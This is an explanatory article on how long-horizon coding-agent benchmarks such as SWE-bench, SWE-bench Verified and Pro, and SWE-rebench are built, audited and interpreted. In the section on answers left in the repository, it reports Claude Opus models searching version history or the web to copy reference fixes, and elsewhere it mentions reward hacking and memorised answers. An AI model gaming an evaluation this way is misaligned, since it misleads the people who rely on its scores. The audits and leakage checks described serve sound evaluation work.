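# Long-horizon benchmarks for AI coding agents: how they are built at scale and what they measure

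## What a coding-agent benchmark consists of and what "long-horizon" means

A coding-agent benchmark is a fixed set of automatically graded programming tasks that researchers use to compare coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it stops. Early code benchmarks, such as HumanEval from 2021, consisted mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. Since 2023 the usual benchmarks have been SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, and its descendants. Newer benchmarks, described as "long-horizon", require hours or days of connected work. The term has at least five meanings, and the same score can mean different things depending on which one applies.

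### The parts of a task

A task starts from a repository snapshot, which is the complete source code of a project just before a known change. The snapshot usually sits in a container, an isolated environment with the right language version and libraries, so that the code behaves the same way on every machine. The agent also gets an instruction, which may be a bug report, a feature request or a much longer specification.

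The agent does not see the reference solution (also called the gold patch), which is the known correct change that the builders used to validate the task. It usually does not see the new tests in the grader either. The grader, or verifier, is the set of tests and checks that decide whether the submitted work passes. To validate a task, the builders run the tests on the snapshot, apply the reference solution, and run the tests again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is called a fail-to-pass test, and it checks for the requested change. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests. They must still pass after the agent's edits, so they detect whether those edits broke existing behaviour.

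*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, describes the harness, or scaffold, as the software that lets a model take many actions: the control loop, the sandbox for tools, the memory, and the retry logic. It reports a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A budget limits the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or time the agent may use. A run, or rollout, is one attempt at one task, from start to final grading. A benchmark score therefore measures a model in a particular harness under a particular budget, even where a leaderboard lists only the model's name.

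### One SWE-bench task, from issue to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) works through a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had opened an issue, GitHub's term for a public ticket reporting a bug or requesting a feature. The user reported that napoleon, a Sphinx extension, formatted the heading "Other Parameters" incorrectly when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on, and included the code suspected of causing the problem and examples that reproduced it.

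The model was SWE-Llama, a version of the open CodeLlama model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained further on this kind of work. It received a single prompt of 20,882 tokens, containing the issue, the full text of the files that the reference solution edits, and a sample of the output format. It replied with a patch, a text file listing lines to remove and add, so it was not yet an agent in today's sense. Being given the right files made the task easier, since an engineer facing the same issue would first have to find them.

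SWE-Llama edited the correct function. In the reference solution, that function checks the setting and then does what a related function already does for ordinary parameters. SWE-Llama left out the check, so its version behaved as if the setting were always on.

To grade a patch, a script resets the repository to the snapshot, activates the matching software environment, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. In this example, the mistake made the patch fail a test that checks the documentation Sphinx produces with the setting *off*. A patch gets no credit unless every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A missing result counts as a failure, and a patch that still will not apply after an automatic repair attempt scores zero.

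The error is small, but it bears on whether such scores measure reasoning about a system. SWE-Llama handled the case in the bug report but got the neighbouring case wrong. Avoiding the error required knowledge of only one setting and one related function beyond the faulty lines, far less than an understanding of how Sphinx fits together.

### The construction of SWE-bench

Jimenez and colleagues collected these tasks from existing pull requests, which are changes that contributors propose to an open-source project and its maintainers merge if they accept them. The team gathered 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. It kept those that had been merged, that resolved at least one issue, and that changed a test file, which suggests that the contributor had written a test for the fix. That left 11,407 candidates.

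The team next ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the reference solution, and discarded the task if installation failed, if anything crashed, or if no test went from failing to passing. It also discarded tasks whose tests depended on functions or classes introduced by the solution, because nobody could guess those names from the issue text. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests. The team set up a software environment by hand for each release version of each project, so the process was not fully automatic. Later users ran the tests in Docker, a standard container system, as *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) describes.

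The codebases average 438,000 lines, but a reference solution edits an average of only 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. Sixty per cent of the tasks have exactly one fail-to-pass test, so most tasks use a single test to check whether the requested behaviour is there. The tasks are also unevenly spread across the codebases, with Django, a web framework, supplying 850 of the 2,294.

SWE-bench became the standard because its tasks came from real users, a test suite could grade them without a human judge, and anyone could extend the collection with newer pull requests. It also left plenty of room for improvement. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues when it had to rely on a simple text search to find the relevant files. To encourage adoption, Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that was cheaper to run. By 2024 the builders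 of quite different systems were reporting results on one version or the other. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists SWE-agent at 12.5% on the full set and, on Lite, AutoCodeRover at 19%, MASAI at 28.33% and Agentless at 32.0%. OpenAI's human-checked SWE-bench Verified and the more demanding SWE-bench Pro kept the same format.

Unlike the other systems in that list, Agentless runs a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the patch, rather than letting the model plan its own course. The four systems used different models and budgets, so their ranking means little. Still, a fixed pipeline could hardly have been competitive if the tasks had required much sustained planning.

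### Five meanings of "long-horizon"

Peng and colleagues separate five quantities that people have in mind when they call a task long-horizon:

- the minimum number of effective actions it requires
- the number of separately checkable milestones
- the depth of the dependency chain
- the duration of the agent's run
- the amount of earlier history visible to the model

Minimum actions, milestones and dependency depth are meant to describe the task, while duration and visible history describe a particular agent's attempt at it. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command can take a long time on a short task, and a harness that summarises old material can keep the visible history short on a long one. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish between a task's horizon, the number of tokens a model can attend to at once, and whether a system retains information between steps or sessions.

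In practice the five tend to rise together, which is presumably why one phrase has served for all of them. An example from Peng and colleagues shows how they can differ. One job is a hundred independent renames in a codebase. The other is a migration in which the agent must change a database schema, then the storage code that uses it, then the API (the interface through which other programs reach the data), then the client program that calls the API. The table applies each meaning to both jobs.

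| Meaning | One hundred renames | Four-layer migration |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum actions | Possibly one, if a single script makes every change | Probably several, with a check after each layer |
| Checkable milestones | 100 | 4 |
| Dependency chain | 1 | 4 |
| Duration of the run | Seconds with a script, far longer by hand | Depends on how often the agent has to go back |
| Visible history | Little with a script, a great deal without one | Depends on what the harness keeps |

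The renames are twenty-five times as long as the migration when measured by milestones, but only a quarter as long when measured by dependency. They may also be shorter when measured by minimum actions. Which of the two is "the long-horizon task" therefore depends on which quantity is being measured.

Peng and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders report two numbers for each task. *Work exposure* is the number of separately checkable stages the task requires. *Dependency depth* is the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage depends on the one before it. If the migration had ten client programs to update instead of one, its work exposure would rise from 4 to 13, but its dependency depth would stay at 4.

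Work exposure and depth matter for different reasons. Every extra stage is another chance for an ordinary slip, so high work exposure lowers success even if the agent copes well with length. The horizon residual allows for this by comparing success on a whole task with a prediction from its separate stages. Depth makes later work rest on earlier decisions, so a poor schema may cause no trouble until the agent reaches the client. A benchmark presumably needs depth to test reasoning over a whole system, since an agent can make many local fixes without such reasoning.

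Both numbers depend on more than the task itself, as Peng and colleagues concede. If the builder treats storage and API as one stage, the migration has a depth of 3. Steps counted as independent can also affect each other during a run. A hundred renames in one conversation share the same visible history, so confusion over the twelfth may still distract the model at the eightieth. With those caveats, each SWE-bench task has a work exposure of 1 and a dependency depth of 1, however large the codebase, because the grader gives one verdict on one change.

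### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of task length is a sixth quantity, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

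METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, asks them to finish each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times per task, within token and time limits. Reviewers look for reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade by exploiting the grader or environment instead of doing the task. Finally METR fits a curve for each agent:

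log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. The agent's general ability sets α, and β is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. The left side is zero when *p* is one half, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The same two parameters give the 80% horizon, which would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon if β were 0.7.

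In March 2025 the horizon of a frontier system was roughly 50 minutes, and the long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months. By May 2026 METR was warning that its suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. That November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

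A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success "half the time" is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably complete some tasks near its horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest, so something other than length accounted for the difference.

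Some of the human times are uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks in its earlier suite and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that guesses are more common among the longest tasks. The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend in time horizons is much more robust than the individual estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either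 direction.

Human completion time, even if measured perfectly, would leave out a good deal. METR's timed professionals don't know the codebase beforehand, so its two-hour task may take much less time for somebody who does. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. METR (2026) warns that they are isolated and well defined, and that the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Performance also differs when no program can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

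Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems from the pattern of successes and failures, then compared it with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They see no reason in principle why the roughly straight-line relationship found elsewhere should hold for longer tasks, which makes it uncertain to extrapolate to horizons of weeks or months.

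For a benchmark builder, the time horizon's most serious omission is task structure. If each rename takes a person three minutes, a hundred of them take five hours, and a four-layer migration might also take five hours. METR would not count the renames as a five-hour task, because it requires coherent units of work that can't be trivially divided among people. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule excludes the crudest cases, but someone has to apply it by judgement when selecting tasks, and the horizon itself doesn't reflect that judgement. Two tasks that pass the rule and take a person five hours each can still differ, as Peng and colleagues point out, in work exposure, dependency depth and grader quality.

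## Auditing the hand-curated issue benchmarks

Grader quality is the best documented of these differences, because engineers have checked two well-known benchmarks by hand, SWE-bench Verified (2024) and SWE-bench Pro (2025). Reviewers went through both task by task before release. OpenAI audited both after release and found serious faults in at least a sixth of Verified's tasks and roughly 30% of Pro's public tasks.

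### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

By 2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge how much software work models could do on their own, and it suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The hidden test checks for a deprecation warning with the exact wording that contributors agreed on in the pull request discussion. The agent never sees that discussion, so even a sensible fix fails.

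To find such cases, 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They scored each task from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the issue description left out too much, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the harshest of the three scores on each question and dropped the task if either was 2 or more. The reviewers faulted the description in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. Including tasks with a few other problems, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks. It then took 500 of the roughly 540 that remained.

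GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the gain came from an easier mix of tasks, but success also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected when impossible tasks are removed.

Long tasks were much less likely to survive the review. The developers had also estimated how long each fix would take, and they put about 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or some 377, at more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of those as it could, but that left only 45, or roughly 12%, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. A larger change presumably gives the tests more chances to require something the issue never mentions.

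### The February 2026 audit of Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3, one of its reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

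| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

A test is too narrow if it accepts only one way of writing a correct solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution that calls its function something else fails with an import error before any test runs. A test is too wide if it checks for behavior the task doesn't describe. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three even though the task describes only one.

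OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they were hard to solve, so the 59.4% fault rate among them doesn't represent the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lax, because agents would repeatedly pass tasks with such tests, keeping those tasks out of the sample. Even the 16.4% minimum is well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it publishes its own results.

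All 82 problems had passed three reviewers in 2024, any one of whom could reject a task. The reviewers probably missed that the tests were too narrow because a test looks reasonable next to the solution it came with. The narrowness shows up only when someone writes a different correct solution and it fails the test.

These faults create a noise ceiling, the highest score an agent could reach on the benchmark by ability alone. If nearly all correct work on the 82 problems fails, the ceiling is about 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. A model can exceed the ceiling only by luck or by knowing something that isn't in the task.

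### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needs a parameter named `edit_only` that is not explicitly requested in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the remark that this parameter might have been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", which could only have come from Django's later history.

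To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every Verified task. GPT-5 was given the full solution and had up to 15 turns to elicit details. Another model graded how much the tested models reproduced, and a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in the strongest cases. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment from the original patch word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, with its line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. These transcripts show that the models had memorised some tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many.

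*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recall benchmark tasks. Experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and noted when its replies contained details that no prompt had yet given. Every model tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

The same team then measured how much agents' scores depend on familiarity with the repositories. Their software disguises a repository without changing what the code does. It renames files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), shuffles the order of definitions, and rewrites the code around the bug. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, although the model with the largest drop was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused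 most of the drop. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions were spent navigating the repository, and in one Django task an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

As a control, the team disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and that model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. A drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so the control is suggestive at best. The disguise also removes legitimate knowledge, since an engineer who knows Django well would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. The drop on Verified does show that part of a score there comes from remembering how a famous codebase is laid out rather than working it out.

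### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which provides evaluation services to AI developers, had built Pro to fix both the leakage and the small size of the older tasks. Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Anyone can download the 731 public tasks. Scale keeps another 858 private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from code that Scale bought from startups, and it publishes only the scores for these.

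The open-source tasks in SWE-bench Pro all come from projects under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The licences are only a legal deterrent, since the code is still on the public web. When OpenAI questioned models about the tasks, it found some recall on SWE-bench Pro, but much less than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a whole patch.

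The Verified reviewers threw out vague issues, while Scale's experts rewrote them for Pro and added a list of requirements and the names of any functions or classes the tests use. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them.

Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that reject valid alternatives. But the additions also do part of the design for the agent. One task is to make Open Library, a book catalogue, fall back on Google Books when Amazon has no record of a title. The requirements specify the four files to change, the main function to add, and exactly when the fallback may run. Somebody has already worked out how the feature fits into the system, and the agent has to implement it. A Pro score is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can reason about a whole system than the size of the patches suggests.

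### The audits of Pro

The day after OpenAI recommended Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a check of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common problem it reported was overly lenient tests. One task requires registration to work without an email address, but every test supplies one. In another task, from the project flipt, the tests were copied from a commit that contained a bug, so an agent has to reproduce the bug to pass.

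OpenAI published its own audit that July, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

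The faults included tests that were too strict, prompts that left out what the tests required, misleading prompts, and tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one prompt that asks for a single space where the hidden test expects two.

The true share may well be higher. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, so the filter seems to have produced few false positives. A filter with so few false positives probably missed some faults in the 445 tasks it didn't flag, which got no detailed review.

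The best model had already scored 80.3%, above the 70% noise ceiling that a 30% fault rate suggests. This is partly because some of the faults are lax tests, which accept wrong work and so don't lower the ceiling. Lax tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Leaving out those tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark has faults that tend to cause correct work to be rejected, which puts the ceiling at about 75% to 77%. The best model must still have passed some tasks whose tests or prompts the reviewers considered unfair. It may have guessed well, remembered the solution or looked it up.

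Datacurve, a startup, also audited Pro's graders by checking individual runs. It picked 30 random tasks, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports 8.5% false acceptances and 24% false rejections, which Datacurve rounds to 8% and 25% on its own site. Together these make up about a third of all verdicts. If both rates are shares of all runs, as that total implies, a reported score of 50% would mean about 65% of the runs had actually completed the task.

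These rates are less precise than about 900 runs would suggest. A faulty grader tends to make the same mistake every time, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 900, and the 24% could be off by 15 points in either direction. Both companies also had an interest in the result. Datacurve published its audit to launch a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and the same judge found almost no faults in DeepSWE's graders. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex harness, had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But the LessWrong post had reported many of the same faults months before either audit, and a commenter there who had checked the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

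### Answers left in the repository

Agents could also find the solution in Pro's environments, which contained each project's full version history, including the commit with the fix. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 searched that history and copied the fix in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed. Copied fixes accounted for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix this way.

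Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found much more copying by the later Opus 4.8. According to Cursor's figures, as relayed by the software vendor blog Hyrax (2026), 63% of the model's successes on Pro came from looking up the fix in the history or on the web. With both blocked, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

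A simple remedy is to delete all history after the date of the issue and block network access, as Epoch AI does when it runs Verified. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a scientific model, describes a similar change to Pro's environments. Scores from before these fixes are hard to compare with later ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because of the copying.

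The official leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, still describes the three rounds of human checks but does not mention the audits. The LessWrong commenter who had checked the whole set raised the problem with the maintainers but got no reply.

### What better checking cannot fix

Even with perfect tests, these benchmarks would be poorly suited to measuring long-horizon work, because the changes they require are small. Of the 500 Verified tasks, 161 require changing only one or two lines, and the average Pro solution changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Verified is also entirely in Python. Pro adds JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it under-represents Java, C++ and Rust.

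Deng and colleagues call SWE-bench Pro long-horizon because a task may take a professional hours or days, but the benchmark's work exposure is still 1, as in the original SWE-bench. The agent never has to build on a design it chose earlier, so a poor design that passes the tests doesn't lower its score.

The labor of hand-checking also grows quickly with task size. Verified took 5,097 reviews to produce 500 tasks, or about ten per task kept. Only 12% of the hour-plus tasks survived, so at three reviews per candidate, each one kept would require 25 reviews. At two hours per review, that would be 50 hours of skilled work. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include review times, but reviewing a change that took somebody a week would presumably take longer than two hours.

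### An audit procedure

A team can combine the methods above to judge how far to trust a benchmark. A small team could do this on about a hundred tasks.

1. **Check that the environment works.** Run the grader several times on the reference solution and on the untouched repository. The first should always pass and the second always fail. Epoch AI leaves out 16 Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines.

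2. **Draw two samples.** Use a random sample to estimate the fault rate. With 100 tasks and a true rate of 30%, the estimate will usually land within 9 points. Separately, collect tasks that strong agents nearly always fail, and some that they nearly always pass. Failures are the quickest way to find strict tests and passes the quickest way to find lax ones, but neither group gives a rate for the whole benchmark.

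3. **Compare the instruction with the tests.** Have at least two engineers do this before they see the reference solution or any agent's attempt. They should list everything the tests demand and mark what an agent could not learn from the instruction or the surrounding code. Then they should list everything the instruction asks for and mark what the tests never check.

4. **Try to prove each fault.** For a test that looks too strict, write a correct solution that differs from the reference and see whether it fails. For one that looks too lax, submit a deliberately incomplete solution and see whether it passes.

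5. **Look for leaked answers.** Delete later commits, cut off the network, and search the logs of earlier runs for commands that read the project's history. Then give the model only the task's ID and a line of the issue, and ask for the patch. An exact answer proves exposure, but a failure to answer doesn't rule it out.

6. **Rescore and publish.** Work out the noise ceiling from the tasks that reject correct work, counting lax tasks separately. Report each model's score on the full set and again on the tasks that passed the audit. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should go without this second score, or without published audit results, leakage checks and a list of the hidden requirements that its tests assume. If two models change places between the full set and the clean one, the original ranking was not reliable enough to choose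 between them.

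## Generating single tasks and test environments automatically

OpenAI needed about ten reviews for every task it kept in SWE-bench Verified. Several groups have since handed most of that work to language models, and two of their pipelines have each produced at least 100,000 tasks. The pipelines create tasks by harvesting pull requests from GitHub, inserting bugs into working code, or removing features from it. Developers use much of the output to train models. The same methods could supply a long-horizon benchmark if the tasks were sound and long enough, but most of the tasks are short.

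### From 29.5 million pull requests to 32,079 tasks

Researchers at Nebius, a cloud-computing company, built two versions of a harvesting pipeline called SWE-rebench. The first reduced about 450,000 Python pull requests to 21,336 tasks (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-rebench*). The second covers 20 programming languages, and *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts at every stage of that version.

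| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of previous stage | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | – | 145,306 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29.1% | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9.4% | 50,797 |
| Repository active enough to be worth installing | 583,809 | 72.5% | 21,692 |
| Runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7.1% | 4,006 |
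| Issue text judged clear | 33,049 | 79.9% | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97.1% | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 survives. SWE-bench kept one in forty, but its builders had picked 12 popular projects beforehand.

The early losses come mainly from pull requests that lack tests to grade with or a linked issue to use as the instruction, rather than from poor-quality changes. The team therefore returned to the repositories it had managed to run, took pull requests that had no issue, and had a model write the instructions. This added more than 120,000 tasks, which the team considers less reliable than the rest.

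### Getting an old project to run

The pipeline loses the largest share of plausible candidates when it tries to run them. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) describe how they used an agent called RepoLaunch to handle installation when building SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories.

RepoLaunch first finds the files likely to contain setup instructions, such as the README, and chooses a base container with the right language version. An agent then opens a shell, installs what the project seems to need, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. A second agent works out the test command and checks the results. If tests fail, it sends the errors back to the first agent. If they pass, RepoLaunch saves the container.

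Many old projects list a library without specifying a version, so the installer fetches the latest release, which may no longer work with code from three years ago. RepoLaunch avoids this by routing Python's installer through a proxy that hides every release newer than the task's code snapshot.

Automatic setup succeeds far more often when the model can react to errors. The SWE-rebench team tried to reproduce 103 working setups that people had built by hand. On the first attempt, a fixed sequence of prompts succeeded 12.1% of the time, while an interactive agent using the same model succeeded 27.1% of the time. With ten attempts, the fixed sequence reached 15.7% and the agent reached 62.7%.

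In the full run, the agent got one attempt per repository, which cost about 8.7 cents in model fees. Ten attempts each would have cost roughly $19,000 instead of $1,900, so the low yield at this stage partly results from a budget decision. Other projects fail because they need credentials for a private package registry, or because the agent picks the wrong compiler version. The design excludes software that needs several services running together, such as a separate database and message queue, since every task has to fit in one container. This is a serious gap for a long-horizon benchmark, because changes that cross several services are a natural test of whether an agent understands a whole system.

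Averaged over the 32,079 finished tasks, each task cost about 6 cents in model fees for installation and took about 49 minutes of machine time for building containers. Manual environment setup for SWE-Gym, an earlier set of 2,438 tasks, took more than 200 hours according to Zhang and colleagues, or only about five minutes per task. But SWE-Gym covers only 11 repositories, so each one took around 18 hours, and automation mainly helps by making it practical to include a wider variety of repositories.

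### Checking the tests and the instruction

Once a project runs, SWE-rebench V2 validates each task much as SWE-bench did, by running the tests before and after applying the reference solution. In compiled languages, it has to rebuild the program between the two runs, or the second would test the old version. It repeats the procedure three times and drops any task whose results change. Three repeats catch only the most erratic tests, since a test that fails at random 10% of the time would still give the same result in all three about 73% of the time.

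Judging the instruction is harder. The pipeline shows each issue to three language models and keeps the task only if all three rate the issue as clear enough. To choose a prompt, the team compared models' verdicts with the verdicts of human reviewers who had screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified. With the chosen prompt, a single model was right in 83% of its objections but caught only 10% of the issues that the reviewers had faulted. The team accepted this low catch rate to avoid discarding good tasks. Three models together should catch more of the faulty issues than one model does, but probably still fewer than half.

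The first version of SWE-rebench relied on a model trained on the same reviewers' scores. The model labelled issue clarity correctly 79% of the time, about as well as always giving the most common label, which applied to about 80% of the validation examples. Its accuracy in judging whether the tests were fair was 67%, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label.

Overly narrow tests were the most common fault OpenAI found in its audit of Verified, and harvested tasks evidently have it too. SWE-rebench reports that correct solutions failed because the tests expected names that weren't in the issue. Version 2 tags suspected cases but leaves them in the dataset, so benchmark builders have to remove them. Given three attempts per task, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of a sample tagged as clean and 6% of a sample tagged as faulty. The tags clearly reflect a real difference between the tasks,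 but the tagging model might also mark a task as faulty because it is hard.

Undetected faults also make scores on fresh tasks hard to interpret. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Some of that gap may come from Verified's answers appearing in the model's training data. Some of it probably comes from unsolvable tasks, since Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that automated collection lets some through and that this can lower scores.

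### Having models write the tests too

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, use agents to supply whatever a pull request lacks, which avoids the large early losses. Their pipeline, Scale-SWE, started with 6 million Python pull requests. Language models selected about 1 million, and agents turned those into 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories, or about one task for every 60 original pull requests.

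When the developers left no suitable tests, an agent reads the merged change and writes two to ten tests. It runs them to check that each one fails without the change and passes with it, and rewrites any that don't. The agent is instructed to test through existing public functions and not to call new ones directly, so that the tests don't require names a solver couldn't guess. Another agent then writes the issue from the change and the tests.

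This process is somewhat circular because the agents infer what the code should do from what the merged change does, so a mistake in the change can become a requirement. If the pull request has no useful description, the issue-writing agent's prompt includes the instruction to "hallucinate the likely error message or wrong output based on logic". Generated instructions can also reveal too much. When the SWE-rebench team had a model compare 509 of its generated instructions with the originals from SWE-bench Pro, 23% revealed some implementation detail and 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

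Four doctoral students checked 100 random Scale-SWE tasks and judged 94 of them valid. With a sample of that size, the true share of faulty tasks could be from about 3% to 12%. The students may also have missed faults, which is a bigger concern than the sample size because the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified missed many.

### Inserting bugs into working code

Inserting bugs requires only one working version of a project, whereas harvesting requires an environment that suits each historical change. The project's existing tests can serve as the grader. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Software or a language model edits the code in a disposable container. The pipeline then runs the tests and keeps the edit only if a previously passing test now fails. That test becomes the fail-to-pass test, undoing the edit becomes the reference solution, and a model writes an issue describing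 the symptom.

The best-known collection made this way is SWE-smith, with 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the three kinds of edit SWE-smith uses: changes written by a language model, mechanical changes such as altering a condition, and reversals of old pull requests.

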